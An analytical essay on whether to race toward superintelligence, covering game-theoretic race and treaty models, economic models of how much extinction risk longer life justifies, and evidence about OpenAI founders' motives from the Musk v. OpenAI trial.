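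This makes Katzke and Futerman's optimism about a treaty less convincing. They argue that a treaty could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect, because the gain from joint restraint is so large. But they also assume that a government regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, as bad as human extinction, which could also make H very large. Their argument is strongest if racing is nearly as likely to end in catastrophe as being left behind, because H is then small.

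Arms treaties often fail because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect checks on a superintelligence project to avoid this problem, because a rival could identify its data centres without going inside, unless better algorithms or training spread over many sites made them less conspicuous. They also think such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this is more doubtful while companies that hope to build superintelligence are selling the general systems they develop along the way.

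### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that holding back may be even more dangerous. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials think that if they build a superintelligence, they have a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing control and destroying humanity. If they hold back, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider equally disastrous for the United States whether or not China controls it. Officials who care only about national survival would go ahead, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one.

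A lead could also make the race safer. In the public version of Armstrong's model, a team with a lead of L can choose a safety level of L/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team twice as far ahead can be twice as careful. If the more responsible country pulls well ahead, it can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay in front. It won't have that option if it starts late.

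Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out several further arguments for it. If AGI could cure diseases and make everybody richer, each year of delay postpones those benefits. Researchers may also need very capable systems to learn how to control them, and those systems might help with the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. And if AI begins to do AI research, each generation could quickly build a better one, and a lead of a few months might become permanent. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay was reportedly influential in Washington, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

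The numerical example is weak because its 20 per cent figure treats China's decision as fixed. If an American race drew China in, the figure might rise to 60 per cent. A treaty that both sides could verify might reduce it to 5 per cent, and holding back would then be safer than going ahead. Advocates of racing can answer that American restraint might also encourage China to race, by making the prize easier to win. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust dilemma, so who is right depends on how China ranks the four outcomes.

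### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a trust dilemma by changing three of its payoffs. They reduce the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and technical work on alignment addresses only some of them. They reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can also make AI safer.

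Showing that a joint race is more dangerous does not remove the temptation to race, because racing alone is still worth 4 and joint restraint 3. The case against racing depends on the other two changes, and people who favour racing will dispute both. The rise to 5 counts the benefits of successful cooperation, which sceptics doubt governments can achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that readers should take only the order of the numbers seriously, but that order is also in dispute.

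One good answer to the claim that safety research needs rapid progress is that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Another is that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and finding that a system is dangerous is of little use to a company or country that would fall too far behind if it stopped.

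Another proposal, made in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. Racing alone would then be worth very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could not stop improvements in algorithms and chips. Such threats could also start a war if one side wrongly believed that the other was about to succeed.

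Rendall, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and colleagues (2026) are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. They expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. If they are right, governments are less well informed than Katzke and Futerman assume. That makes an attack less likely, but it also makes restraint less likely, since a government that does not take the danger seriously has little reason to hold back.

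Rendall and his co-authors add that leaders might still risk war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even if nobody attacked, a race could push countries into letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, because commanders would have less time to think.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters as much as both sides suppose. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and argues that they affect a country's power mainly through diffusion, meaning how widely and how well its economy and armed forces use them. A country could invent the electric motor and still fall behind one that put motors in more of its factories.

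In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this history to military power. They thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. On this view, an army's strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Countries must manufacture these weapons, and robots that could speed up the work have improved more slowly than chatbots. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country can remain competitive without being at the technological frontier.

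If Ding is right, the prize for inventing AGI first is much smaller than the total value of AGI, and the contest formula predicts less spending on the race to invent it. Countries would still compete, but they would gain more from training engineers and helping ordinary businesses adopt AI than from building the most powerful system.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this may be right for AGI, but they treat superintelligence as a possible exception. If its abilities grew suddenly enough, the first country to build it could act before the technology spread. Electricity gave no country that opportunity, so its history is limited evidence about a technology that could improve itself. But the leading country would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could steal or attack the system. A faster jump in abilities would also increase the danger that nobody would remain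 in control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

### When a desire leads to a race

The contest formula can show how much depends on whether rivals share the benefits. Suppose a technology is worth T to each rival if that rival wins, and (1 − e) × T if somebody else does. Everybody gets the shared part whatever happens, so they compete only for e × T. Each then spends

e × T × (n − 1)/n².

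If the technology is worth $1 trillion (T) and there are two rivals, each spends $250 billion when the winner takes everything (e = 1). When the loser still gets nine-tenths of the benefit (e = 0.1), each spends only $25 billion, even though they want the technology just as much. Doubling the technology's value while halving its exclusivity would leave their spending unchanged.

Power over a rival is highly exclusive, because two countries can't dominate each other. When Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), he was treating e as close to 1. Wealth is less exclusive, since customers and imitators usually get much of the benefit. A cure for ageing might be the least exclusive of the three, because a patient gains nearly as much from a rival's drug as from one developed at home. Someone who hopes to be saved by it may accept considerable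 danger to get it sooner, but has little reason to care who finds it.

A technology can also go unbuilt when everybody shares the prize. At e = 0 the formula gives no spending, because each rival would rather wait for somebody else to pay. Everyone's strong wish for long life could therefore produce less research than a few governments' wish for power, unless someone makes the beneficiaries pay.

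The models treat a country as a single player, but particular people make its decisions. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power among the dangers of winning, because a superintelligence could let a few people take control of their own country. A leader who wanted to be one of those people would have a reason to race. The leader could then be in a prisoner's dilemma while the country was in a trust dilemma, and might break a treaty even though most citizens would be better off if the country kept it.

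## Economic models of how much risk a longer life is worth

Someone with no rivals could still rush to build superintelligence if they expected to die before ordinary medicine could stop ageing. The race models leave out this motive because their competitors only want to beat each other. Some economists and philosophers have therefore studied a simpler choice, in which nobody competes and people must decide whether a richer or longer life is worth a chance that everybody dies.

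These models describe what someone with certain values ought to do. They imply that people who want a long life should behave differently from people who want money, and observers could look for that difference.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the rising cost of better chips, imagines an AI that could make everybody much richer but might also kill everybody. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a planner decides whether to use it on behalf of the whole population, including people not yet born. If the planner goes ahead, there is a single, immediate chance of extinction. The planner should accept that risk if

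(1 − risk) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The result depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When it is 2, the satisfaction that a person gets from a year of life is

7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A person with average consumption gets 6 units a year. Doubling their consumption raises this to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Economists call this bounded utility. Jones chose the 7 to fit estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

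To get total welfare, the planner adds up these units over all future years and gives later years less weight. With mortality m and growth g, the total is

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g),

where 0.01 is the yearly discount after allowing for births. Without AI, Jones assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. The total is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. The table repeats the sum for different kinds of AI. Jones gives all the cutoffs except the one for longer life without faster growth, which follows from his formula.

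| What AI does | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Halves mortality, with growth still 2% | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Raises growth to 10% and halves mortality | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Makes consumption infinite and halves mortality | 466.7 | 30.4% |

Infinite wealth adds little because people's utility per year is already close to its ceiling of 7 units. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and each added year brings another 6 or 7 units, with no ceiling in the model on the number of years. Jones writes that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

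These figures depend heavily on the assumed risk aversion. If it is 3, the planner accepts a 1.9 per cent risk for 10 per cent growth alone, and 26.5 per cent if AI also halves mortality. If it is close to 1, satisfaction has almost no ceiling, and the planner accepts a 35 per cent risk for faster growth and 93 per cent for infinite consumption. Jones finds such recklessness unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. The risk accepted for an AI that halves mortality stays above 25 per cent at all three values, so the case for taking a large risk to live longer depends less on this assumption than the case for taking one to get rich.

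When Jones lowers the discount rate, giving the future more weight, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. This is partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Jones also describes a world with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the population. A planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction for that. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself have little reason to accept the 91 or the 50 per cent figure.

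Jones's planner must also make a single decision, with no option to wait while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, models a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk of extinction by 5 or 10 per cent of its level. In most of his cases the pause reduced welfare because it postponed growth. It helped only if the value of extra consumption fell slowly as people got richer, and either the planner gave the future heavy weight or the pause cut the risk by the full 10 per cent. Houlden also found that ordinary growth weakens the case for a dangerous AI, since people who turn it down will get richer anyway. His pause delays only wealth, so the model leaves out the people who would die if a pause also delayed a cure for ageing.

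### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of their condition. He considers only people alive today and looks for the choice that gives them the most years of life.

Average life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people that age die each year. If that rate never rose, they would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence that has a chance x of killing everybody therefore increases life expectancy if

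(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, with no change in quality, it would fall to 33 per cent.

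The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching at all. Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk, because people might do better to wait until researchers have reduced it. Suppose the risk starts at p and safety work removes a fixed share of what remains each year. If r is the continuous rate of this decline (0.105 if a tenth disappears each year), the best delay in years is

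(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if that comes out negative. The formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that point, another year of safety work would no longer save more lives on average than would be lost by waiting. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a tenth of the risk disappearing each year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 per cent. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

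People may also care less about years in the distant future. To discount them by 3 per cent a year, Bostrom replaces m₀ + r with m₀ + 0.03 + r in both formulas. The table shows the result for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Its delays come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the risks at launch follow from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay, discounted | Risk at launch, discounted |
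|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29.1 years | 37% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, but if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little and, without discounting, people should launch at once. Discounting makes the most difference in the slow case because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years count for only about 33 and the ordinary 40 years count for 18, so success is worth less than twice as much as doing nothing. If nobody could make the AI any safer, the highest acceptable risk would then be 44 per cent instead of 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure, the most quoted in Bostrom's paper, therefore depends on giving a year of life more than a thousand years from now the same weight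 as next year.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the one before. He points out that few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the time they have left. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and life after launch is twice as good, the best wait is 6.7 years with discounting alone and 8.4 years with this adjustment. He bases the adjustment on estimates from health economics, which presumably come from choices about ordinary lifespans. Nobody knows whether people's attitudes to living to 80 rather than 70 are a useful guide to how they would value living to 1,400.

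In a more elaborate model, safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone has released it widely, because researchers can test the real system. Bostrom therefore favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be longer if the system keeps failing safety tests. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

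His model also shows how the wish for a long life could lead people to slow AI down. Suppose that in five years doctors learned, without AGI, to slow the decline of old age by 90 per cent. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for a safer superintelligence as would die with today's medicine during a wait of 5 + (45 × 0.1) = 9.5 years. People would have far less reason to hurry, even though they wanted to live just as much as before.

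### A choice at 30 and at 75

Bostrom expects old and ill people to want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do. To see how large the difference could be, suppose that a company could launch one now, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, or in 20 years' time, with a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that a 30-year-old has a 95 per cent chance of living another 20 years and a 75-year-old has a 15 per cent chance, which is roughly right for a rich country. Their chances of living to benefit are:

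| | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 80% | 95% × 95% = 90% |
| 75-year-old | 80% | 15% × 95% = 14% |

The 30-year-old should wait, and would prefer an immediate launch only if its risk were below about 10 per cent. The 75-year-old would do better with an immediate launch even if its risk were 85 per cent. They disagree completely, although they want the same thing and believe the same facts. (The sum ignores the ordinary years they would live while waiting, which matter little beside 1,400.)

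Bostrom's formula would instead favour launching now for the 30-year-old, because it assumes that a person's risk of death is the same every year. If a 30-year-old has 50 years left on average, a constant death rate would be 1/50, or 2 per cent a year, and they would have a 67 per cent chance of living another 20 years. Their chance of benefiting from the later launch would then be 64 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent from launching now. But few people die in their thirties and forties, so the formula greatly exaggerates what young adults lose by waiting.

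The same problem affects his results for the whole world. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but he also reports 170,000 deaths a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's roughly 8 billion people. At that death rate, and with the risk falling by a tenth each year, his rule would be to launch when the risk fell to about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. The threshold would rise again as today's population aged. Even so, a starting risk of 20 per cent would justify waiting several years, rather than the eight months Bostrom calculates. His general point that people die during a delay still holds, but his case for very short delays is much weaker.

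### Future generations, access and consent

The most important objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. He acknowledges this and does not commit to any particular policy. His 2003 work found that even a very long delay could be best for humanity if it made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that Bostrom can always fall back on his disclaimer when critics call the paper reckless, while policymakers may take the paper as a reason to rush. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for having published this half of the analysis first.

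Counting future generations can greatly change the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that for each person alive today, a hundred more would be born later if humanity survived, and that each would live for 80 years. If their lives count equally and AI does nothing for them, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 14 per cent. If AI would also give them lives of 1,400 years, it rises again to about 94 per cent, because never building AI would deprive them of those longer lives too. Jones's results for a patient planner rise sharply for a similar reason. But future generations would lose nothing if people today waited 50 years for a safer system. Concern for them is therefore a strong reason for delay, even if it is not a reason to give up superintelligence for good.

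Both models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. Neither model considers outcomes worse than death. If an AI that escaped control might keep people alive in misery, the acceptable risk would be lower still.

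The people who bear the risk might also not be the ones who live longer. Bostrom's calculation assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be (0.1 × 1,400) + (0.9 × 40) = 176 years, and the threshold would be 77 per cent. But the other nine would face the same chance of being killed and gain nothing. Bostrom recognises that the leading country, or the people who launch the AI, might benefit more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of his paper.

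Bostrom does discuss fairness between people at different stages of life. He argues that if policy gives priority to people who are badly off, it should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long. He rejects the objection that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, so the young should come first. He thinks people who say this confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and that extra years would be just as valuable to somebody who had their health and friends back. That seems a good reply if the treatment restores health as he supposes. If it merely prolonged frailty, the objection would still be fairly strong.

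Some people also care about things besides their own survival. Bostrom says an old person might accept a delay for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might accept some haste for the sake of a grandparent, so he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, although many people, himself included, also care about later generations.

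The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient decides about their own operation, but whoever launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, but he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accuses Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning the subject. A defender could reply that calculating the odds of an operation is different from performing it without permission, and that people need the odds before they can consent. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

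### Would AI deliver the extra years?

Even with everyone's consent, the bargain would be bad if the treatment did not work. Bostrom assumes that death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully. Elsewhere in the paper he accepts that many medical advances need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, though he says this about systems just short of AGI. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but drugs against ageing would still take years to test. If a treatment arrived 20 years after the launch, the 75-year-old's chance of benefiting from an early launch would fall from 80 to 12 per cent.

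When the possible gain in lifespan is so large, the formula justifies large risks even if the gain is very unlikely. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that a superintelligence that spares humanity will also give people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they live for the usual 40. Average life expectancy is then (0.01 × 1,400) + (0.99 × 40) = 53.6 years, so people should still accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction. By the same reasoning, a Chinese emperor with ten years left who gave an elixir a 1 per cent chance of adding centuries to his life should have drunk it even if it had a 58 per cent chance of killing him. Yet the elixirs had no chance of working. The formula only works out what follows from an assumed chance of success, so it can't be used to check whether that assumption is reasonable.

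The case that superintelligence could lengthen life is stronger than the case for elixirs, because medicine has already cured many diseases and no known law of physics makes ageing unavoidable. But nobody has measured the probability, and both Jones and Bostrom have to assume how far death rates would fall. Jones assumes much less than Bostrom, only a doubling of life expectancy, and his planner still accepts a risk of more than a quarter.

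### What people should do if the models are right

If people want superintelligence mainly for the money, the richest should be the most cautious. In Jones's simplest model, a planner can run a dangerous AI for as long as they like. The planner should keep running it while the growth it brings, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With risk aversion of 2, that value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average. An average American (c = 1) puts it at 6 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes half the average puts it at 2.5 and would accept 4 per cent. Someone who consumes a hundred times the average puts it at 699 and should refuse anything above about 0.014 per cent.

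On this model, a billionaire who knowingly takes a 10 per cent risk of extinction cannot be doing it to buy more things. They might want many more years of life, or they might want prestige or power, which the model leaves out. Or they might think rivals will take the risk anyway. Wealth could still explain why investors and employees with much less money join in, and why anybody who thinks the risk is tiny goes ahead.

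Among people who want a long life, those who are old or seriously ill should want AI sooner than the young do, at any given level of danger. People who want a long life should also be more willing to wait for it when other treatments for ageing look promising. People who think only of themselves should generally accept more danger than a planner who also counts future generations.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, concludes that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish people would take bigger risks than humanity should. For example, a developer who will accept a 20 per cent risk will not deploy AGI while the risk is 30 per cent. If somebody publishes a method that halves the risk to 15 per cent, the developer will deploy it, exposing everybody else to a risk they had not faced before.

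Evidence on whether old people are in more of a hurry is thin. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

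This shows that many very old people value the time they have left, which supports Bostrom against the idea that life after 70 adds little. But it doesn't show that they would risk that time to gain more. Someone who won't exchange two months for a year of perfect health may be just as unwilling to risk the whole year on an operation that might kill them, even at good odds. The patients were also discussing one more year of life rather than centuries.

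Häggström doubts that ordinary people would take the bet. He guesses, without survey data, that most would think the question mad if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. By Bostrom's argument, Häggström's age of 58 gives him more reason to hurry than most people have, but he finds the idea of rushing abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

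Häggström is only one example, and he may think the danger is greater than Bostrom does. Bostrom points out that old people could oppose haste because they consider AI very dangerous, love their grandchildren or misunderstand their own interests. These other explanations make it hard to test the prediction that the old and ill would prefer an earlier launch. A useful survey would state the chance of disaster and the chance of a longer life, ask each person to choose a launch date, and compare people of different ages who accepted the same odds. Asking only whether people would like to live to 150 would help little, because the question leaves out the risk. If the old and ill did not choose earlier dates, either they want the extra years less than the models assume or they care more about what happens to everyone else.

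How people spend their money would be better evidence than their answers to a hypothetical question. Someone who mainly wanted to live longer would have good reason to fund ordinary research on ageing as well as AI. That research might extend their life without any risk of extinction, and it would make it less risky for them to wait for a safer machine.

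## What the builders of AI have said and written about their motives

A lawsuit has made public much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another before the company was rich. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued the organisation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes. No court case has made public similar records from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so outsiders know those founders' motives mainly from what they chose to say in public.

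### How far to trust each kind of source

Private notes deserve the most trust because their writers had nobody to impress. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that Brockman kept a journal hundreds of pages long, and that nobody knew it existed until Musk's lawyers revealed it in January 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) reports that he told the jury the entries were a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of his actions or feelings. He had a reason to play them down, but people do write down ideas they later reject.

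Private emails are weaker evidence, because their writers usually wanted something from the reader and may have shaped their reasons to suit. Testimony is weaker still. Lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can challenge a witness, but these witnesses were describing events up to eleven years old, with billions of dollars at stake. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

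Public essays and interviews deserve the least trust, as OpenAI's launch shows. The announcement that Musk and Altman drafted in December 2015 described a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The founders may well have believed this, but in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

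OpenAI's founders gave different reasons for openness in private and in public. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to the others that they should share less of their science as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine, saying that OpenAI gave away its research because this would most benefit the world. He warned that OpenAI might later keep dangerous technology to itself, but he didn't mention recruitment.

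Lawyers on both sides also chose which private papers the public would see. Musk's court filing quoted Brockman's note of 6 November 2017 that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of company that can make a profit while pursuing a social purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of that day's notes, in which Sutskever says his preferences are not fixed and he could be happy in the non-profit. The post did not discuss the most embarrassing line in Brockman's journal, which was about money.

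### Wealth

In August 2017 OpenAI's founders were considering a company that Musk would control. Brockman wrote in his journal that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (Sherwood News, 2026) dates the entry to August 2018, which must be a mistake, since Musk had left by then. *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives 2017.

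In a longer extract that 3DTested reproduces, Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He wanted both wealth and a say in the company, and the entry does not show which mattered more to him.

An email from the following month is better evidence than the journal entry. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected sooner to the control Musk was asking for. They had little reason to invent this, because they wanted the good opinion of the people they were telling. They also offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk as a partner, but nobody accepted.

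On 4 May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it. According to Local News Matters, he said that $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Brockman had given the other $29 billion to the non-profit, and Brockman conceded that he had not. Molo also produced a 2015 email in which Brockman told a possible donor that he would give $100,000 himself, which he never did.

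Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to the non-profit's mission, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He pointed out that the non-profit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. The size of that stake supports his claim that the company has served the mission, but it doesn't show what he would have done if the mission and the money had conflicted.

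Some of the founding team clearly gave up money at the start. In February 2016 Brockman listed what his recruits could earn elsewhere, including a verbal offer from Facebook to one founding researcher of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI had originally offered its founding team $175,000 each, plus shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman then ran. Someone who wanted only to be rich, and who could not foresee OpenAI's success, would have gone to Facebook.

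But OpenAI could not rely on such people for long. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He told Musk that he thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, then asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the next day. In January 2018 Brockman reported that when OpenAI lost people, pay was almost always the reason.

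The trial did not settle whether anyone had acted out of greed, because the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026 the nine-person jury found that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

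The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Musk said about his former colleagues. Even a ruling on the merits would have been only indirect evidence of their motives. It would have settled whether Altman and Brockman had broken a duty to a charity, but people can break such a duty with good intentions or keep it while hoping to get rich.

### Power, and the fear of other people's power

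OpenAI began with an email that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world.

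Altman's conclusion does not follow from the claim that AI was inevitable, because a new laboratory might affect how soon AI arrived and how carefully people built it. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a competitor usually makes everybody less careful. Altman may have thought that the benefit of a responsible competitor outweighed this effect, but he did not compare the two in the email. He was also asking for help from a rich man who had already warned publicly about AI, so he had a reason to present the plan as a defence against Google.

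His answer to concentrated power would still have given a few people considerable power. In June 2015 he proposed that a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever this was not obvious.

Musk's fear of Google seems to have been sincere, since he repeatedly expressed it in private and spent money to act on it. In February 2016 he told Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He urged OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. A few days earlier he had written that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Following that rule can drive a race without good reason, as happened with the missile gap.

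A second fear, of China, soon became an argument for making OpenAI a for-profit company. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit business in AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project later.

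The founders then began to fear one another. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, recorded at the end of August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on one condition, an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He described a board that would grow to twelve or sixteen people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

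A week later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the heading "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, Sutskever wrote, but the negotiation had convinced him and Brockman that control was extremely important to Musk. For example, Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had said he hated the job.

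Sutskever and Brockman also wrote in the email that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

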